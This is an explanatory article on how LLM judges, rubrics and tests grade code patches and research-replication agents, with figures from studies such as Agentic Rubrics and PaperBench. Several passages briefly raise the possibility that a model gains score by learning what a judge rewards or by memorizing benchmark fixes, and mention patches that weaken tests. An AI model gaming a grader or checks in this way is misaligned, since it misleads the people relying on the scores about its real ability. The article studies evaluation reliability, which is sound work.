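LLM judges do much better when they compare a program's output with a known answer. *Compile by Training* (Deng, Nie and Shieber, 2026) uses such a judge to grade small models that perform a single text task, such as sorting email by urgency. The judge receives the task description, the input, one correct output and the model's output. Deng and colleagues call the share of outputs it accepts *LLM Exact Match*.

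They labelled 128 outputs themselves to test two judges. Their error rates correspond to these counts:

| Judge | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 88 | 1 of 40 | 0.977 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6 of 88 | 2 of 40 | 0.938 |

The sample is small, so with one mistake in 40, the true false-accept rate could plausibly be as high as 13%. Both judges still did far better than GPT-4-turbo did on code.

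The prompt tells the judge to ignore formatting that the task doesn't specify, but to enforce any format it requires and reject different values, missing items and the wrong order where order matters. Under these rules, the judge should accept the swapped keys in the first section's JSON example. The rules also make it clearer how to treat an age in quotation marks, which the judge should reject only if the task requires a number.

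The language-model judge corrects many false rejects. When Deng and colleagues tested it on tasks where an earlier system had never produced an exact match, it accepted 22.4% of that system's outputs.

### Why outputs are easier to judge

A model that judges code without running it has to work out what the program would do on every input it might receive, including rare ones. Judging an output is easier because the program has already been run, and the model only has to compare two pieces of text for one input. A reference solution helps less than a reference output, since a correct program can look completely different from the reference. Fetanat's judge had a reference solution and still approved most of the broken code.

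The comparison between GPT-5.5 and GPT-4-turbo exaggerates the difference, because GPT-5.5 is a much newer model. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026) offers a fairer comparison, using Claude Haiku throughout to decide which answers from AI-written simulators were safe to release. Of the answers Haiku released, 1.1% were wrong when it judged the answers themselves and 3.5% were wrong when it judged the programs. With a method based on testing the programs, the figures on the same two sets were 0.2% and 0.1%. Because the sets differed, what Haiku judged may not explain the whole gap between 1.1% and 3.5%.

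Having a reference output seems to matter as much as judging outputs instead of code. In CodeJudgeBench's test-prediction task, judges had to decide which of two proposed outputs was right without a reference output, so they had to solve the problem themselves. Most judges did worse on this task than on judging code. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 79.5% compared with 82.0% on code.

Matching against a known answer also works well in security. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge checked whether reported flaws matched the evidence for known ones and agreed with two human annotators on 48 of 50 reports. Judges that follow a list of criteria can be similarly accurate. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 disagreed with people on 3.61% of 941 decisions, slightly more than the 3.29% on which two of its own runs disagreed.

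These results suggest that recent judges are reliable on narrow comparisons, but none of these studies tested whether a recent judge would notice Fetanat's brackets.

Judging outputs has its own costs. Someone has to run the program, and the verdict covers only the inputs they tried.

### When there are no tests

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that writing the missing tests is much harder for language models than judging code. The models it tested were fairly good at judging correctness, with F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.90 (1 would be perfect). The tests they wrote caught at least 94% of wrong programs but accepted only 19% to 42% of correct ones.

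Most of those false rejects came from tests that also rejected the reference solution. Among the tests that accepted it, the false-reject rate was 5% or less. One known correct program is therefore enough to filter out most of the bad tests, but a benchmark without tests may not have one.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, detect incorrect programs without tests or a judge. They ask a model for several programs for the same task, then run them on the same inputs and compare the outputs. If two programs give different outputs, at least one must be wrong. The method identified about two-thirds of the incorrect programs, with no false alarms on the average task. It misses mistakes that all the programs share.

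The reasoning also depends on each input having only one correct output. In the first section's example, if two people tied for oldest and two correct programs named different ones, the method would count the difference as an error.

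## Rubrics: scoring a patch against a list of requirements

An LLM judge asked whether a patch is correct must first work out what the task requires. With a rubric, one model lists the requirements before receiving any patches, and another checks each patch against the list.

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an agent write a rubric for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The agent reads the issue, then explores the project's code as it was before the fix. It writes yes-or-no criteria with weights of 3 (essential), 2 (important) or 1 (nice to have), under four headings:

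- File change: whether the edits are small and in sensible places.
- Spec alignment: whether the patch does what the issue asks.
- Integrity: whether it avoids damage such as weakened tests or mass renaming.
- Runtime: how the new code should behave when it runs.

A judge then reads the patch and marks each criterion as met or not met, without running any code.

Here is an invented rubric for the task of making Seaborn's `PolyFit` handle missing data, applied to a correct patch and to the wrong patch that passed SWE-bench's hidden tests. Neither patch adds a test.

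| Criterion | Weight w | Correct patch | Wrong patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves missing values out of the fit | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Drops the whole row if either value is missing | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Doesn't change the fit when the data are complete | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds a test with missing data | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The score is the share of the total weight that the patch earns:

S = Σ w·s / Σ w

where s is 1 for a criterion the patch meets and 0 otherwise. The weights add up to 9, so the correct patch scores 8/9, or 0.89, and the wrong one scores 5/9, or 0.56. The rubric does better than the hidden tests here. But 0.56 is a generous score for code that can fit the wrong curve, and if the judge misread the second criterion, the two patches would tie.

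### Choosing the best of 16 patches

Raghavendra and colleagues used these scores to choose among patches. Two small models each wrote 16 patches per task, and each model's highest-scoring patch became its answer. The table shows how often the chosen patch passed the hidden tests.

| Method of choosing | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
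| Similarity to a patch written by an agent | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| LLM judge without a rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| The hidden tests themselves | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Judging with a rubric has a modest advantage of about four points over judging without one, and it appears with both models. Part of this advantage comes from letting the model that writes the rubric explore the code. When the same model wrote rubrics from the issue alone, results fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder.

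Exploring the code can also make a rubric too specific. For one task, the rubric written from the issue alone had the vague requirement that a patch "targets code paths handling relational operators in the parser". The one written after exploring the code required a `visit_Compare` method in a particular class. That is much easier to check, but a correct patch might handle comparisons somewhere else and lose points for the same reason that patches without `get_annotation` failed SWE-bench's tests.

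Raghavendra and colleagues also looked at patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. In a sample of 100 tasks, 54% of the unmet criteria pointed to something useful, such as a case the patch had missed. The other 46% were redundant, too specific or mistaken. GPT-5 classified the criteria, so these percentages also depend on a language model's judgment.

### From choosing patches to measuring agents

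Gerek and colleagues use the same kind of score to measure coding agents' performance. They want to let companies compare agents on their own projects, where tests may be missing or hard to run. They work for Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics, so they have a commercial interest in the method. They published their rubrics and the judge's verdicts, so others can recalculate the results.

The agent is told to write criteria that any correct patch can meet, and to give requests for new tests or documentation a weight of at most 1. The project's version history is removed so that the agent can't look up the fix. The agent learns only the length of the reference patch. If that patch changes L lines, the target is about 8 + L/12 criteria, up to a maximum of 60. The length-based target probably isn't essential, because rubrics worked equally well on 44 tasks when the agent chose the number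 of criteria itself.

The median rubric has 10 criteria and costs 25 cents. The judge, GPT-5.4, receives the issue, the patch and the criteria, but not the weights. Judging costs about half a cent per patch, so grading 15 patches for one task costs roughly 33 cents, including the rubric.

### Do patches that pass the tests score higher?

To validate the score, Gerek and colleagues graded 7,291 patches that fifteen systems had submitted to SWE-bench Verified, and compared the scores with the test results. They measured agreement by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a single task, this is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means that every passing patch scored higher than every failing one, and random scores would average 0.5.

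If a task's passing patches score 0.9 and 0.6 and its failing patches score 0.7 and 0.3, they form four pairs of one passing and one failing patch. The passing patch scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

AUROC can be calculated only for tasks with at least one patch of each kind, which 400 of the 500 tasks had. The mean over those tasks was 0.826. The rubric ordered every pair correctly on 109 of them and did no better than chance on 35.

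This is good enough to rank patches, but not to decide which ones pass. Passing patches scored 0.836 on average and failing patches 0.513. A cut-off at 0.836 would accept 17.9% of the failing patches. A cut-off just above 0.513 would reject only 7.8% of the passing patches, but would probably accept close to half of the failing ones, whose median score was 0.50.

Gerek and colleagues also ranked the fifteen systems by the average score of their failing patches. They left out the passing patches because those score higher, so including them would largely have reproduced the pass rate. The rank correlation with pass rate was 0.968. The systems' pass rates ranged from 25% to 79%, which makes them easier to rank than a group of similar systems.

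The strongest system's failing patches scored only 0.062 below its passing ones, compared with a gap of 0.480 for the weakest system. The gap may be small because the tests wrongly rejected many of the strongest system's patches. It failed 104 tasks, and OpenAI's audit had found flaws in 82 of the benchmark's tasks, though the two groups may not overlap much. Or strong models may make mistakes that are hard to see by reading a patch, in which case the score will become less useful as models improve.

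### What a score of 0.8 means

A score of 0.8 is an estimate that the patch meets 80% of the rubric's requirements, by weight. It isn't the patch's chance of passing the tests or the share of the work that is done, because a patch can meet nine requirements out of ten and still not run.

Scores from different rubrics aren't comparable either. Gerek and colleagues had the agent write three rubrics for each of 100 tasks, and the same patch's score changed by about 0.11 on average from one rubric to another. Scores varied much less when the same rubric was reused, and 275 of 400 patches received the same score five times in a row. Comparing two agents on one task therefore requires the same rubric for both.

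Even correct patches often lose points. The 500 reference patches, all of which pass the tests, averaged 0.814. Only 59 met every criterion, and 47 scored below 0.5. Some patches may have real shortcomings, but others probably lost points because a criterion was unnecessary or the judge made a mistake.

### Where the rubric and the tests disagree

One disagreement between the rubric and the hidden tests comes from a test that requires a value that isn't in the issue. Django's date menu crashed if someone submitted an enormous year. Most systems fixed this by returning the same kind of text that Django already returned for other invalid dates. Django's developers returned `0-0-0` instead, and the hidden test accepts only that value. All fifteen systems therefore failed the test, although nine of their patches scored 1.0 on the rubric.

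The rubric seems right to accept those patches, but it has a similar flaw. It requires the older kind of text, although the issue apparently doesn't say what to return, so the reference patch scores only 0.773. *RubricCraft* (2026) describes a rubric as "a test oracle written in natural language", and like any other oracle, a rubric can impose a choice that the task leaves open.

In another Django task, the rubric caught a fault that the tests missed. Django was adding a table's default sort fields to SQL's `GROUP BY` clause, which determines how a query groups rows. One patch stopped this but also stopped adding fields that the programmer explicitly asked to sort by. The rubric had a criterion about explicit sorting, and the judge correctly marked it as not met.

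However, the patch's score of 0.083 makes the fault look more serious than it was. The criterion about explicit sorting has a weight of 3 out of 24, so failing it alone would lower the score by only 0.125. Gerek and colleagues say that the judge could reasonably have marked three other criteria as met, which would raise the score to 9/24, or 0.375. They also say that two criteria describe the developers' method instead of a requirement. Leaving those out as well would raise the score to 9/18, or 0.5.

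The judge can also miss a fatal defect. A patch for Astropy made the requested changes but left a stray `**kwargs):` in another function. Python can't load a file that contains this line, so all the tests failed, yet the patch scored 0.943. The case resembles the stray brackets in Fetanat's experiment, although GPT-5.4 is far newer than Fetanat's judge. None of the runtime or integrity criteria covered whether the code was valid Python, so the judge may have applied each one reasonably and still approved a broken patch. A syntax check would have caught the mistake.

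Some disagreements are due to inconsistent judging. One task required changing a single default setting, and twelve systems made the same effective change. Four of the criteria depended only on that change, but the judge marked all four as met for five patches and all four as not met for the other seven. Four patches changed nothing else, and three of them scored 0.76 while the fourth scored 0.24. The judge couldn't open the code that uses the setting, so it may have been guessing what the change would do.

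Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, measured how often judges make such mistakes. They collected human verdicts on 843 criteria for coding agents. GPT-5.4 had a balanced accuracy of 89.4%, the average of its accuracy on criteria that were met and on those that weren't. The human annotators scored 90.5% against the final, agreed verdicts. GPT-5.4 may do better on patches, because these criteria covered everything an agent did during a task, which is much longer than a patch. But if each verdict had a 90% chance of being right and the errors were independent, all the verdicts on a ten-criterion rubric would be right only 35% of the time.

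### Validating against flawed tests

Gerek and colleagues propose rubrics partly because tests can be wrong, but they use tests to show that the rubrics work. If a test rejects a correct patch and the rubric gives it a high score, the AUROC falls even though the rubric is right. The AUROC of 0.826 could therefore understate how good the rubrics are. It could also overstate this if the rubrics and tests share mistakes, such as requiring the developers' solution.

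The method used to choose the agent's instructions makes shared mistakes more likely. An automatic optimizer revised them using 809 patches from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, with test results as the correct answers. The instructions received full credit when a passing patch scored exactly 1 or a failing patch scored less than 1, and no credit when a failing patch scored 1. On a task like the one with the enormous year, this penalizes instructions that lead the agent to give a score of 1 to a valid fix that fails the tests.

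Of the 500 validation tasks, 85 had also been used for this tuning. The mean AUROC was 0.760 on those tasks and 0.838 on the other 415, so tuning does not appear to have inflated the results on the tasks it used. It could still have biased the results more generally, because the 415 tasks come from the same benchmark and their tests have the same kinds of flaws.

The tuning gave no reason to score one failing patch higher than another, so any information in the scores about how failing patches differ comes from somewhere else. To check whether that information is correct, Gerek and colleagues suggest asking people to rank several patches for the same task by how close each is to a finished solution.

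### A bonus for resembling the reference

Among patches that passed the tests, those similar to the reference patch averaged 0.872, and those written differently averaged 0.777. To measure similarity, Gerek and colleagues replaced variable names with placeholders and split the added code into sequences of three symbols. They counted a patch as similar if it contained at least half of the reference patch's sequences.

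The difference was largest for criteria about which files to change. Some of these criteria apparently describe where the developers made their fix, despite the instructions to allow any correct solution. The benchmark was public before Anthropic trained the model that wrote the rubrics, so the model may have memorized some of the fixes. It may also have arrived at the developers' solution just by reading the same code.

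The rubric still measures more than resemblance to the developers' fix. On 198 tasks that had both similar and different passing patches, the AUROC was 0.885 for the similar patches and 0.759 for the different ones, well above chance. But an agent that has memorized the developers' fixes, or writes code in their style, would score higher than an equally good agent that does neither.

### PaperBench: rubrics written by experts

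OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses much longer rubrics, written by people. Agents had to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference without using the original code. Each paper's rubric took several weeks to write, and one of that paper's authors helped develop it. Together, the rubrics contain 8,316 yes-or-no criteria.

Each rubric is a tree. The whole replication is at the top and branches into the paper's main contributions, then into smaller and smaller requirements. The judge scores only the requirements at the ends of the branches. Each item above them gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the score at the top is the final result.

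Unlike the rubrics for patches, these depend partly on running the code. The grader copies the agent's work to a fresh machine and runs it, and the judge then sees the log and any files it produced. The judge was o3-mini, at a cost of $66 per submission. Starace and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones on attempts to replicate five papers. It had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random marking. Here are the results for each type of criterion:

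| Type of criterion | Judge's F1 score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 papers | Best human attempts, 3 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code seems to implement a requirement | 0.72 | 35.4% | 72.4% |
| A required step ran | 0.82 | 1.8% | 20.4% |
| The results agree with the paper | 0.94 | 0.7% | 8.9% |
| All criteria | 0.83 | 21.0% | 41.4% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best agent in the main experiment, but nearly all of its score came from code that looked right. The judge was also least accurate when grading code, which fits the pattern in the previous section that judges do better on outputs than on code. Even the human score of 41.4% doesn't mean people replicated 41.4% of the results.

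A cheaper version of the benchmark, PaperBench Code-Dev, uses only the criteria about code and doesn't run anything. For OpenAI's o1, its scores correlated at just 0.48 with those on the full benchmark. This is a reason for caution about any rubric that relies on reading code, though replicating a paper leaves much more room for error than fixing a small bug.

The agents' PaperBench scores are now very old, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) found no later ones, but newer projects have adopted similar methods. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) uses 3,128 checkpoints to grade replications in the social and behavioural sciences. *SA-Bench* (2026) scores each claim in a paper on a five-level scale instead of yes or no. Its judge agreed with people on about 87% of 200 claims. Many of the disagreements were about whether an incomplete piece of code deserved 0.5 or 0.25, a question that doesn't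 arise with yes-or-no criteria.

Writing rubrics by hand is too slow for large-scale training. Starace and colleagues found in 2025 that models couldn't reliably write a whole rubric, and *RubricBench* (2026) reports that they still tend to put minor details ahead of the main requirements. Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, nevertheless used automatically generated rubrics as a training reward, and reports that the judge agreed with human assessments. The resulting 27-billion-parameter model, Faraday, outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it hadn't trained on. If a similar judge graded those tasks, some of Faraday's advantage could come from learning what such judges reward.

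Partial credit shows small improvements on tasks that almost no agent can complete, but it can also make an agent look closer to success than it is. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports both partial credit and full reproduction rates for 93 replication tasks across 12 research areas. The best agent earned 59.08% of the partial credit but fully reproduced only 13.98% of the tasks, and no agent fully reproduced any of the 71 hardest.
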